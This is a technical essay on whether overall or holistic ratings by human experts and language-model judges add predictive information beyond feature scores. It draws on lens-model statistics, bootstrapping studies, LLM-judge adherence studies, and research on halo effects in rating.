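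These results don't show whether the experts' judgments would have improved the formulas. That depends on how strongly the two predictions correlate with each other, which can't be determined from the averages in the table. For job performance, the average correlation with the outcome was .44 for the formulas and .28 for the experts. If the two predictions correlate with each other at .3, a regression that uses both explains 0.22 of the variance in performance, compared with 0.19 for the formula alone. If they correlate at .5, the gain shrinks to 0.005, and at .64 it is zero.

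### A judge against a model of the judge

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested the effect of replacing experts' judgments with a formula's imitation of them. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each of 861 psychiatric patients seemed, based on the patient's scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the ratings from 11 of the MMPI scores, without using the diagnoses, and then used the predicted ratings in place of the real ones. In the notation of the lens model equation, this replaces $H$ with $\hat{H}$, the judgment without the remainder that the regression can't predict.

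The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at .28, and the typical model's at .31. Eighty-six per cent of the models predicted better than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the others, the figure was still 72 per cent.

The lens model equation explains how this can happen. A model of the judge correlates with the outcome at $G R_Y$, so it predicts better than the judge whenever

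$$G R_Y(1-R_H) > C\sqrt{(1-R_Y^2)(1-R_H^2)}$$

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by applying their own rule inconsistently. The right side is the accuracy the judge gains from the remainder. Goldberg's averages were $G = .68$, $R_Y = .46$, $R_H = .77$ and $C = .08$, so the loss is about .07 and the gain about .05.

So the remainder, which made up about 41 per cent of the variance in a typical psychologist's ratings, was mostly but not entirely noise. At a $C$ of .08, adding the ratings to a regression on the 11 scores would raise the explained variance by about 0.005. Dropping the remainder can improve a judge's predictions even though it contains some information, because the raw rating includes it at full size, whereas a regression can give it a very small weight.

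Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists reversed the result. The average correlated with the diagnoses at .35, and the model of that average at only .33. Averaging cancelled out much of the random error, $C$ rose to .13, and the possible gain over the 11 scores was about 0.013. A single rating can therefore make a judge's remainder seem less informative than it is.

Even this gain is not evidence that the psychologists detected a quality missing from the scores, because they worked only from the questionnaire profiles. Their remainders could contain little besides noise and non-linear readings of those scores. Paul Meehl, who collected the data, had picked this diagnosis because clinicians believed that it depended on patterns across the scores, which a simple sum would miss. Goldberg notes that later research failed to confirm that belief.

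### Judges who find their own evidence

Outside such experiments, experts usually gather some of the evidence themselves, so the remainder can contain more information. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected lens model statistics on 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers (249 tasks in the version published in 2008). On average, models of the judges correlated with the outcome at .64, and the judges themselves at .55. The average $C$ was only .05, but many laboratory experiments didn't report it, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed zero for those because of how the experiments generated their data.

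$C$ averaged .03 when experimenters gave the judges the cues and .13 when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that the judges used information missing from the researchers' models. $C$ was also higher for experts (.17) than for novices (.03). At the average predictability of the experts' tasks, a $C$ of .17 adds about 0.013 to explained variance, while the novices' figures give a gain of less than 0.001. But the experts and novices did different tasks, so expertise may not be the cause.

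A small average is a poor guide to any one task, because the gain depends on the square of $C$. Karelaia and Hogarth report that almost all of the lens model statistics varied across nearly their full possible range. In a task of average predictability, a judge with a $C$ of .4 would add 0.06.

In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) found that replacing judges with models of them worked better when the outcome was objective than when it was subjective or a test score. This may be because a judge and the person who supplies a subjective outcome share impressions that the listed cues miss, much as a judge and users may both prefer long answers.

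### Rare and decisive facts

Defenders of expert judgment reply that an expert may notice a rare, decisive fact that no formula includes. Meehl's own example was a man with a broken leg. A formula might reasonably predict that he will go to the cinema this evening, but anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he won't. The missing advice in the ibuprofen answer is a similar fact.

A small average $C$ doesn't rule this out. Suppose a decisive fact occurs in one case in a thousand and lowers the outcome by three standard deviations. An expert who notices it every time, but otherwise adds nothing, raises the share of variance explained by only 0.009. A study as large as Goldberg's would contain fewer than one such case on average.

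The evidence against the defence is that experts see too many exceptions. Most of the psychologists in Goldberg's study would have predicted better if they had always kept to their own usual weighting. In Kuncel and colleagues' data, before any correction, the formula correlated more strongly with outcomes than the experts' judgments did in 24 of the 25 samples, although many of the experts knew things that the formula left out. In the remaining sample, of 38 students, faculty ratings correlated with later achievement at .74 and the formula at .54, and the faculty had a measure of earlier achievement that the formula lacked. This fits the defence, but 38 students are too few to establish much.

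Kuncel and colleagues dispute the related argument that experts can adapt when a job changes and a formula can't. They say the main dimensions of job performance have been stable for decades, and a weighted sum still predicts well if its weights are somewhat off. If a real change did occur, an expert could revise the weights and let the formula apply them. The formula can also take account of a rare fact if the expert can name it and record it as a separate mark. A pharmacist who feels uneasy about an answer but can't say why can only give it a lower overall score.

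### When a part says more than the total

Educational testing has the mirror-image problem. An exam board already reports a total and wants to know whether a subscore, such as the algebra part of a mathematics test, tells anyone more. Shelby Haberman, in *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2008), compared two ways of estimating a student's true subscore, meaning the average they would get over many equivalent tests. One estimate uses the observed subscore and the other uses the observed total. On his criterion the subscore has value only if it gives the better estimate:

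$$\rho^2(s_t,s) > \rho^2(s_t,x_t)\,\rho^2(x_t,x)$$

Here $s$ and $x$ are the observed subscore and total, $s_t$ and $x_t$ are their true values, and $\rho^2$ is a squared correlation. The left side is the subscore's reliability. The right side is the squared correlation between the true subscore and the true total, multiplied by the total's reliability.

A total score can measure a feature better than a short, noisy score for that feature does. Suppose a clarity score has a reliability of 0.60 and the total has a reliability of 0.90. If true clarity correlates with the true total at 0.90, the squared correlation times the total's reliability is 0.81 × 0.90 = 0.73. This exceeds 0.60, so the total measures clarity better than the clarity score does. If the correlation is 0.70, the product falls to 0.44 and the clarity score is the better measure. The two are equally good at a correlation of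 about 0.82.

A subscore that fails the test may still improve the estimate when combined with the total, just as two noisy measurements can be better than one. The test also works for a holistic score from a separate judgment, as long as that score's errors are unrelated to true clarity. It compares only how well each score measures the feature, so it doesn't show which score better predicts an outside outcome, such as what users prefer.

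### People rating text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared people's overall ratings of language-model answers with specific errors that people marked in them. The ratings reflected a fairly wide range of errors but under-represented factual ones. An assertive tone affected how many factual errors people perceived, so the marks were not fully reliable either. These comparisons show what the ratings depend on, but testing whether the ratings predict correctness beyond the marked errors would require an independent check of the facts.

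In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities for future events, often with a written explanation. Their forecasts can then be checked against what happened, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score more than 55,000 explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics on past events or oversimplifying a complex situation. They then used regression to combine the pattern scores into one composite.

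People had also rated the quality of some of these explanations. The paper calls these scores "ratings of rationale quality", which suggests that people judged each explanation as a whole rather than scoring separate features. On the same explanations, the correlation with the accuracy of individual forecasts was .07 for the human ratings and .23 for the composite. The correlations with a forecaster's accuracy over a whole season, which depends much less on luck, were .40 for the human ratings and .50 for the composite. Unlike the human ratings, the composite was weighted to predict accuracy, which gave it an advantage.

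Raters also favoured long explanations. The square root of the word count correlated with the average human rating at .62, though length had almost no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts. If length is completely unrelated to accuracy, removing its influence from the ratings would raise their correlation with accuracy only from .07 to about .09, so this bias explains little of the gap between .07 and .23.

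In a second set of forecasts, human helpfulness ratings predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts about as well as the composite did, but they were again weaker at identifying accurate forecasters. The low figure of .07 may therefore be partly due to the particular tournament or to how its raters worked.

Given these correlations, the ratings could add more information for whole seasons than for individual forecasts. For individual forecasts in the first tournament, the ratings would add about 0.005 to the explained variance if they were uncorrelated with the composite, and nothing if they correlated with it at .3. For whole seasons, the ratings would add 0.03 if they and the composite correlated at .5, and the gain would reach zero only at .8.

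## What tests on language-model judges found

Some studies of language-model judges predict the overall score from the judge's feature scores and measure how much remains unexplained. Others remove the overall score from a model that predicts human ratings and measure how much worse the predictions get. Only the second method directly measures the information the overall score adds, but the first has produced more striking numbers.

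### Rebuilding a judge's verdict

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For each question, the judge compares a model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. It gives a verdict on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, each on a five-step scale from much better to much worse. It then considers how much each criterion should count for the task and gives an overall verdict on the same scale. The judge gives all six verdicts in one reply, and the researchers convert them to scores from 1 to 5.

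They fitted two regressions to each judge's scores. The linear one is

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall score in comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ the score on criterion $j$, and $\epsilon_i$ the remainder. The polynomial one adds the square of each criterion score and the product of each pair, which makes 20 terms instead of 5. The products allow one criterion's effect to depend on another, for instance if correctness counts for less in an unsafe answer. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two $R^2$ values. It is the $R_H^2$ of the lens model equation, the share of variance in the holistic score that the features explain.

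| Judge | Linear $R^2$ | Polynomial $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

The criteria explain between 10 and 74 per cent of the variance in the overall verdicts, depending on the judge. For comparison, 11 questionnaire scores explained about 59 per cent of the variance in a typical psychologist's ratings in Goldberg's study. The 15 extra terms raise $R^2$ by at most 0.04, so interactions of this simple kind explain little of the variance that the linear model leaves unexplained.

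The formulas measure fit on the same judgments that set the coefficients, which overstates adherence. The overstatement is probably small, because each setting compares about a dozen models on 500 questions. With about 5,000 judgments, 20 useless terms would raise $R^2$ by at most 0.004. If the regressions used only 500 data points, the figure would be about 0.04, and most of DeepSeek's gain from the polynomial terms could be an artefact. Either way, the regressions would probably explain less of the verdict on new questions.

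### Criteria that move together

Feuer and colleagues also found that the judges hardly distinguished between the criteria, a pattern the researchers call factor collapse. In one setting, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above .93, averaged over the four judges. If all five criteria correlated at exactly .93, a single dimension would account for 94 per cent of their combined variance, and changing the weights would barely change the total.

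The judge's instructions create some of the overlap. They say that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, and they count following any style instructions as part of correctness. The choice of models probably matters too. The models in this setting range from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. A weak model's answers tend to be worse than a strong model's on almost every criterion, so even a perfect judge would produce high correlations. The correlations alone can't separate real differences between models from a judge's failure to tell the criteria apart.

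Collapse makes DeepSeek's low adherence harder to explain. The judge is told to weight the criteria differently from task to task, and a single regression can't reproduce shifting weights. In the earlier example of factual questions and stories, shifting weights left half the variance unexplained, but that assumed accuracy and style were uncorrelated. If the two scores correlate at $\rho$, the regression explains $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance. At $\rho = .93$ that is 0.965, because the scores are so similar that it matters little which one the judge follows.

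This argument holds only if the correlation of .93 applies to individual judgments. If the correlation describes how the criteria rank whole models after averaging over 500 questions, the criteria could still disagree often on single answers, and shifting weights could explain more of the remainder. Feuer and colleagues define a method for fitting separate weights to clusters of similar questions. If adherence rose sharply within clusters, the judge would be following its instructions and the low overall figure would be misleading.

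### Noise, bias or quality

A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), treats the remainder as bias, which it defines as a systematic departure from ideal judgment that comes from factors outside the rubric. It estimates a judge's sensitivity to bias as $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where $R^2$ is the adherence. The result is 0.51 for an adherence of 0.74 and 0.95 for one of 0.10. The paper's method pulls the judge's scores towards a central value and adds random noise, so that biases up to the measured size are unlikely to shift the published scores by more than a chosen amount.

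Under this definition, the judge that gave the ibuprofen answer a 4 was biased, because neither accuracy nor clarity covers the missing advice. That is a reasonable complaint about a benchmark that is supposed to measure its own rubric, and the Arena-Hard instructions also forbid the judge to use any other criteria. But the 4 would be more useful to users who want to know whether they can take the two drugs together. So whether the remainder is a fault depends on what the score is for, and $1-R^2$ is the same in both cases.

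The remainder may also contain no systematic influence. One source of error is the software that extracts verdicts from the judge's text, which recorded a tie when it could not find a verdict. This happened in 0.06 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's criterion verdicts, but in 13 to 21 per cent of DeepSeek's when it judged without reasoning. If ties replaced a random 21 per cent of the criterion scores, for all five criteria together, and the average score were a tie, $R^2$ would fall by 21 per cent, so a judge that followed its criteria perfectly would still reach 0.79. If the overall verdict were missing from the same replies, $R^2$ would not fall at all. Extraction errors therefore can't explain a figure of 0.10, though they make the comparison between judges less fair.

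A larger possibility is that the judge would give a different overall verdict if asked again. Repeated scoring can measure this. Suppose a researcher runs the judge twice on every comparison, and the two sets of overall scores correlate at $r$. If the runs differ only by chance, then $1-r$ of the variance is random, and no predictor that is independent of the random variation can explain more than $r$. The unexplained variance then splits into two parts:

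$$1 - R^2 = (1-r) + (r - R^2)$$

If $r$ is the correlation between a judge's two runs, then $1-r$ is noise, and $r-R^2$ is a stable response to something that the criteria miss or that the regression combines wrongly. If GPT-4o-mini's two runs correlated at .85, its remainder of 0.26 would be 0.15 noise and 0.11 stable. For DeepSeek, whose adherence ($R^2$) was 0.10, nearly all of the remainder would be noise if the runs correlated at .15, but 0.70 would be stable if they correlated at .80. The criterion scores have to come from a different run than the overall score they predict, because a misreading that affected both in the same reply would inflate $R^2$.

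In the follow-up, Feuer and colleagues ran each judge five times to measure its natural variation. They included this variation in their estimates of bias, but the same runs could also be used to calculate the correlation $r$.

When Feuer and colleagues fitted the regressions to the benchmark's final rankings instead of to single judgments, the linear $R^2$ was 0.998 and the polynomial one 1.000. They conclude that the ranking method hides uncertainty. If each model supplies one data point, the polynomial result is uninformative, because 21 coefficients can fit a dozen points perfectly whatever the data. The linear result is harder to dismiss, since it would still be about 0.996 after a correction for the small number of models. Averaging over 500 questions removes nearly all random variation, but it would preserve any quality that some models' answers have more of than others'. The high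 linear figure therefore indirectly suggests that the overall scores reflected little of any such quality beyond what the criteria already capture. The part of the scores that the criteria don't explain could still carry information about single answers, which is what matters when a judge's scores guide training.

The part of a judge's holistic score that the features don't explain can be stable without measuring quality. *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments, found that judges could repeat their verdicts very consistently and still severely favor answers because of their position. Swapping the order of the answers exposes this particular bias. Because schematic adherence is calculated without any outcome such as human votes, a judge with an adherence of 0.10 might add a great deal of information or none.

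### How closely people follow their own criteria

An adherence of 0.74 would be easier to interpret with a comparable figure for people. *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides one for speech. Three listeners per pair heard an English recording and two Japanese versions of it, then chose the better version overall. Most of the Japanese versions were synthetic. The listeners next compared the two versions on speaker likeness, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio artefacts. They could declare a tie on any of these five dimensions, but not on the overall choice.

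To rebuild the overall choice, the researchers scored each dimension as the votes for version A minus the votes for version B, divided by the number of listeners. If two listeners preferred A's timing and one heard no difference, timing scored +2/3. The researchers added the five scores with equal weights and used logistic regression to turn the sum into a probability that the majority had chosen A overall. They fitted this model on four-fifths of 302 pairs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every pair had been tested. Pairs from the same source stayed in the same fifth.

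The equal-weight sum predicted the majority's overall choice in 93.0 per cent of pairs. A more flexible model, with separate weights for each dimension and for how often listeners heard no difference, reached 92.1 per cent and had a slightly worse log loss (0.228 against 0.209). The accuracy gap is three of the 302 pairs, so the two models performed about equally well. This fits Dawes's finding that equal weights often predict well, but it doesn't show that listeners cared equally about the five dimensions. With so few pairs, estimation error may have cancelled out any gain the flexible model got from better weights.

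Accuracy and $R^2$ are different measures, but one can be roughly converted to the other if the scores follow a bell curve. An $R^2$ of 0.74 then corresponds to agreeing on the better answer about 83 per cent of the time, while 93 per cent agreement requires an $R^2$ of about 0.95. By this estimate, the listeners' overall choices followed their criteria much more closely than GPT-4o-mini's did.

A second set of pairs, with Spanish in place of Japanese, weakens that contrast. The equal-weight sum was right in 82.6 per cent of these pairs, roughly GPT-4o-mini's level. The Spanish panels also disagreed more, splitting two to one on the overall choice in 52 per cent of the development pairs with three votes, compared with 40 per cent for Japanese. Three new listeners could easily reverse a split decision, and no set of criteria can predict that. Noisy votes can therefore make people appear to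 ignore their own criteria about as much as the best judge in Feuer and colleagues' study.

Two features of the design may have raised the figures. The listeners made the overall choice first, so they may have adjusted their later answers to fit it. The researchers also built the pairs to differ on the five dimensions, for example by using a different speaker's voice or letting a foreign accent through. Ordinary recordings might differ in ways not on the list, and Huo and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't prove the list complete.

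In the same project, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro acoustic measurements, calibrated on human votes, as hints for four of the five dimensions. On test pairs, its agreement with people on the dimensions rose by 6.3 points on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights A, B and tie verdicts equally. Its accuracy on the overall choice changed by −1.5 points, with an interval from −7.0 to +4.0. If the model had derived its overall verdict from its dimension verdicts, improving those should have improved the overall verdict too, though the interval is wide enough to hide a modest gain.

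Smaller judges that the researchers trained showed a sharper split between performance on overall verdicts and on individual dimensions. A judge that learned from a 30-billion-parameter model chose the better version in 73.8 per cent of pairs and scored 44.6 on the dimensions. One that learned from a teacher already trained on the task reached 71.7 per cent and 52.2. The first judge gave better overall verdicts despite much worse dimension scores, so its verdicts probably drew on the recordings in ways that those scores didn't capture. Measuring the added information would require predicting the human choices from the judge's dimension scores, then checking whether adding its overall verdict improves the prediction.

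### Removing the overall score

In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) ran a removal test of this kind on conversations between people and a chatbot that helps with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Eight of the nine questions in their rubric cover naturalness, the grounding of answers in sources, three aspects of citations, redundancy, conciseness and efficiency. The ninth is about how satisfied the user would be overall, on a scale from 1 to 4.

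GPT-3.5 answered each question in a separate call. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to every possible response, not just its top choice. For example, if the model put 55 per cent on a 3 and 45 per cent on a 2, recording only the 3 would leave out how close the two were.

A small neural network then predicted how a particular person would answer. With $x$ for the full list of GPT-3.5's probabilities and $a$ for the person, it calculates

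$$z_1 = \sigma\big((W_1+W_1^a)[1;x]\big), \qquad z_2 = \sigma\big((W_2+W_2^a)[1;z_1]\big)$$

and turns $z_2$ into probabilities for each possible rating through a last layer of the same form. The weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ are common to everyone, while $W_1^a$ and $W_2^a$ adjust them for one person. The network can thus learn that one rater is generous and another cares mostly about citations. It first trains on people's answers to all nine questions, then only on their overall satisfaction. The researchers call it a calibration network, but it also does the work of a flexible regression on the feature scores.

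The training data came from 250 conversations with simulated users, for which 24 professional annotators supplied 741 usable evaluations. For the final test, 13 of these annotators held 223 conversations with the chatbots and rated their own satisfaction. The table gives results on these real conversations. Correlation is between predicted and actual satisfaction, and error is the root-mean-square error in rating points.

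| GPT-3.5 answers given to the network | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Overall question only | .211 | 0.784 |
| All nine questions | .350 | 0.422 |
| All except overall satisfaction | .287 | 0.554 |
| All except citation presence | .075 | 0.573 |
| All except efficiency | .161 | 0.510 |
| All except citation optimality | .192 | 0.506 |
| All except conciseness | .254 | 0.532 |
| All except grounding in sources | .279 | 0.471 |
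| All except citation suitability | .311 | 0.497 |
| All except naturalness | .313 | 0.463 |
| All except redundancy | .348 | 0.424 |

Removing the overall question takes away GPT-3.5's answer to it, but the network still predicts the human satisfaction rating. The comparison is therefore a nested-model test with eight feature scores as the baseline, and adding the overall score improves the predictions. Without it, the correlation falls from .350 to .287 and the error rises by about a third. Hashemi and colleagues report both changes as statistically significant. Removing any one of five other questions lowers the correlation more than removing the overall question does, but only removing the citation-presence question raises the error more.

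### How a weak score can help

On its own, GPT-3.5's overall answer predicted people's satisfaction poorly. Before calibration, its average rating correlated with satisfaction at .143 and had an error of 0.901, worse than the 0.82 from predicting the same number every time. Calibration raised the correlation only to .211. Hashemi and colleagues take this to suggest that the model can help assess satisfaction only when asked about finer details. But removing the overall answer made the full forecast worse.

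As with the physicians and the risk score, a weaker predictor can still add information. If a linear regression combines the eight-question forecast (.287) with the calibrated overall answer (.211), the result depends on how strongly the two correlate with each other. If they are uncorrelated, their squared correlations add up and the combined forecast reaches .356. It reaches .315 if they correlate at .3 and .297 if they correlate at .5, and the gain disappears at about .74. The reported .350 is close to the uncorrelated case, but it would be surprising if predictors built from one model's nine answers about the same conversation were nearly uncorrelated. However, the network isn't a linear regression, and random error in the reported correlations could easily account for the match.

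An overall score can improve a prediction even when it has no correlation with the outcome. Statisticians call such a predictor a suppressor. Suppose a model gives polite conversations higher scores, whether or not they solve the user's problem. Its feature score is quality plus politeness, and its overall score is politeness alone. If quality and politeness are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the feature score explains half the variance in quality and the overall score explains none. But subtracting the overall score from the feature score leaves exactly the quality, so the two scores together explain all of the variance.

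The fitted weight on the overall score is −1 in this case. A developer who gave it a positive weight by hand, because it had passed a test for added information, would count politeness twice and make the total worse. Hashemi and colleagues' network could learn a negative influence if that fit the data better, so their result supports including the overall answer in a fitted model but not adding it to a fixed sum.

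### How large the gain was

The two columns of the table imply very different gains from including the overall question. Squaring the correlations gives 12 per cent of the variance explained with the question and 8 per cent without it, a gain of 0.04. Comparing the squared errors with the baseline error of 0.82 gives 74 and 54 per cent, a gain of 0.19.

These figures are hard to reconcile. A forecast that correlates with the ratings at $r$ can't have an error below $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times their standard deviation. On the simulated conversations, the error from predicting the average was also 0.82, so the ratings' standard deviation is roughly 0.82. The full network's correlation there was .401, which implies an error of at least 0.75, but the reported error is 0.396. Part of the gap might arise if the correlations were computed separately for each person and then averaged, since a network can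 reduce its error considerably just by learning who gives high ratings. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

In the table, three of the versions with one question missing have correlations below .211, though they still include the overall answer, which reaches .211 alone. Extra inputs can't make the best possible forecast worse, so the network evidently learned patterns from the simulated conversations that didn't carry over to the real ones. Some of the loss after removing the overall question may also come from an unlucky fit rather than missing information. Retraining the network several times from different random starting points would show how much the correlations vary by chance.

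A correlation of .35 across 223 conversations has a standard error of about .06 even if the conversations are independent, and these came from only 13 people. The drop of .063 is between two forecasts of the same ratings, so its standard error may be smaller, but an interval based on resampling people would make the result easier to judge.

The test also doesn't show why the overall answer helped. It may have captured whether the chatbot's advice was correct, which none of the eight other questions is labelled as asking. It may also have been one more noisy measurement of the listed features. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding a question about correctness and asking the existing questions in several wordings.

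Even people's own answers to the eight questions didn't fully predict their satisfaction. When Hashemi and colleagues gave the network only these answers, its predictions had a correlation of .625 with each person's satisfaction. Adding GPT-3.5's answers raised the correlation to .717. The model's answers thus added information beyond the person's own feature scores. That information could reflect qualities outside the list, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model's overall answer from that of its other eight.

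GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and a stronger judge could either increase or reduce what the overall score adds. Its overall score would probably be more informative, but its feature scores would also improve, leaving less for the overall score to add. The weights are also specific to these conversations. Removing the question about whether citations were present hurt the forecast most, which makes sense for technical support with links to documentation but would be surprising for a short story or a conversation about grief.

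## When the general impression colours the feature scores

Feuer and colleagues predicted each judge's overall verdict from its criterion scores. Their regressions would fit equally well if the judge had chosen the verdict first and then scored the criteria to match. The criterion scores would then contain little information beyond the verdict. Psychologists call this influence of a general impression on specific scores the halo effect.

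### Three causes of the same correlations

Suppose a judge's accuracy, clarity and overall scores each have variance 1, and every pair correlates at .64. At least three processes can produce exactly these figures.

The features may cause the overall score. In this case, accurate answers tend to be clear, and the judge scores accuracy and clarity separately. The overall score is then 0.39 × accuracy + 0.39 × clarity, plus some random variation. It is redundant because the features predict all of it except the random part.

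The overall impression may instead cause the feature scores. For example, if a confident tone impresses the judge, each of the three feature scores could be 0.8 × that impression plus its own random variation. The feature scores would then be redundant with one another. A rubric with ten criteria would give ten measurements of the same impression, and the overall score would be an eleventh.

A real quality, such as the writer's care, may instead cause the accuracy, clarity and overall scores. Careful writers check their facts and also write clearly. If each score is 0.8 × the writer's care plus an independent error, the overall score is another measurement of care, and including it helps cancel some of the error.

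The table shows how much of the variance in an outcome the scores explain in each case.

| What links the scores | Outcome | Two feature scores | With the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features cause the overall score | Accuracy plus clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tone causes all three | Factual correctness, unrelated to tone | 0 | 0 |
| Tone causes all three | Approval by users who react to tone as the judge does | 0.78 | 0.84 |
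| The writer's care causes all three | The writer's care | 0.78 | 0.84 |

In every row the features explain half the variance in the overall score, so neither schematic adherence nor any other analysis of these correlations can distinguish the three processes. Editing the answers can help. If someone makes one claim in a clear answer false without changing the style, and the clarity score falls, that score depends on something other than clarity.

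In research on human raters, "true halo" is correlation between feature scores that reflects a real link between the features, and "illusory halo" is correlation that the rater introduces. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) lists three possible causes of illusory halo: a general impression affects every mark, one striking feature dominates the others, or the rater doesn't grasp how the criteria differ. *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models* (Lance, LaPointe and Stewart, 1994) cites an earlier experiment in which the general impression best explained the errors. For language-model judges, failure to distinguish the criteria is at least as plausible a cause, and it could also produce the factor collapse that Feuer and colleagues found.

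### Attempts to subtract the halo

The term "halo" comes from Thorndike (1920), who described raters' tendency to think of a person as generally good or inferior and to let that feeling colour their judgment of particular qualities. He found this tendency in superiors' ratings of US Army officers. The army had raters mark physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately, and emphatically instructed them to judge each one independently.

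An old textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives some of Thorndike's figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, his marks for intelligence correlated at .51 with those for physique, .58 with those for leadership and .64 with those for character. Intelligence may well help a cadet to lead, so part of the .58 could be real. A real correlation of .51 between intelligence and physique is harder to believe.

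Sixty years later, Landy and colleagues proposed a statistical correction that uses regression to predict each feature rating from the rater's overall rating, then keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted ratings. *Obtaining “Purer” or “Poorer” Criteria for Test Validation* (Nathan and Tippins, 1987) describes the aim as a purer measure of performance against which to check employment tests.

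The correction subtracts the part of each feature score that the overall rating predicts. This works if the overall rating contains only the bias. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* (1982) objects that if the rating also reflects real performance, the correction removes that too. Suppose accuracy and clarity are unrelated and equally variable, a judge measures both perfectly, and the overall rating is their sum. The correction then leaves only half the difference between the two scores, with opposite signs for the two features. An answer that scores 9 on both gets the same corrected scores as one that scores 3 on both. The corrected scores also correlate at −1, although the original scores were uncorrelated and there was no halo to remove.

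In *Statistical control of halo* (1982), Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell replied to this critic, Murphy, and to two others, Hulin and Harvey. *Control of Halo Error* (1985) repeated the objection and recommended multiple regression instead, with halo as a suppressor variable. A regression would subtract the overall score in the earlier example of a judge that rewards politeness, but not in the example of perfect accuracy and clarity scores. Unlike Landy and colleagues' correction, which needs only the ratings, regression also needs an outcome to predict.

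Later experiments suggested that high correlations between ratings are weak evidence of bias. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), people rated videotapes in which the real correlations between the rated qualities differed widely. Those differences had only a small effect on the correlations in the ratings, and raters overestimated the correlations only when the real ones were small. In *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (1997), Solomonson and Lance found no relation between the size of the real correlations, called true halo, and the amount of error.

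A rating coloured by a general impression can still be useful. *Appraisal Ratings, Halo, and Selection* reports a study of sales staff in which none of the three scales of a customer service questionnaire correlated with supervisors' ratings about eight weeks later, but an overall scale derived from all three did. The paper presents this as support for the view that supervisors mainly report a global impression, and that this impression is a useful measure of performance. The overall scale may have done better partly because combining three scales cancels some of their error.

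Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, concluded that researchers had not agreed on what halo means. *Nature and consequences of halo error* proposed that applied researchers stop using halo indices as outcome measures, because nobody could reliably separate true halo from illusory halo.

Eckes and Jin tried a newer model that sorts raters into two groups. Normal raters find some criteria harder to satisfy than others, while halo raters treat all criteria as equally hard. Among 12 people who had marked German essays by 206 language learners, the model flagged three as possible halo raters, but it fitted the data no better than a simpler model without the two groups. The two-group model could also miss a rater whose impression of an essay raises every mark by the same amount, because that rater's marks would still show some criteria as harder than others.

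### An audit of essay judges

Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and analysis rules for the 2026 essay audit before collecting the scores. The audit covers 2,377 essays, 1,400 in English and 977 in Portuguese. Students in Brazil wrote the Portuguese essays as practice for ENEM, a national exam. The 12 judges marked each of these essays on five competencies, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, and gave all five marks in one reply.

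To separate halo from the real quality of the essays, the audit used a many-facet Rasch model:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives essay $n$ the $k$-th mark on the scale for competency $d$ in scoring round $r$. The essay's general quality is $\theta_n$, the judge's severity is $\alpha_j$, and the competency's difficulty is $\delta_d$. The other two terms allow for differences between rounds and between steps on the scale.

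Sunkavalli subtracted the model's expected mark for each case from the actual mark and standardised the difference. If a judge's differences on two competencies correlate across essays, the judge favours some essays on both competencies by more than their estimated quality explains. The halo statistic is the average of this correlation over the ten pairs of competencies.

The statistic averaged .264 across the 12 judges, ranging from .15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The raw marks correlated much more strongly, at .48 to .79 depending on the judge, but good essays tend to be good in several ways, so much of that correlation could be true halo.

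The model estimates an essay's quality mostly from the judges' own marks, so it counts any impression they all share as quality. If all 12 judges overrate long essays, the statistic won't detect this. The statistic can also indicate halo where there is none. The model has only one number for an essay's quality, so two competencies that really are more closely related than the rest will look like halo.

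The planned comparison was between the judges and trained people who had marked two sets of English essays. The human markers' figures ranged from .00 to .07 on set 7 and were .26 on set 8, with a pooled baseline of .148. The judges' average had to exceed this baseline by more than .10, and it cleared that threshold by .016. But the judges and the human markers had marked different essays, in different languages and on different traits.

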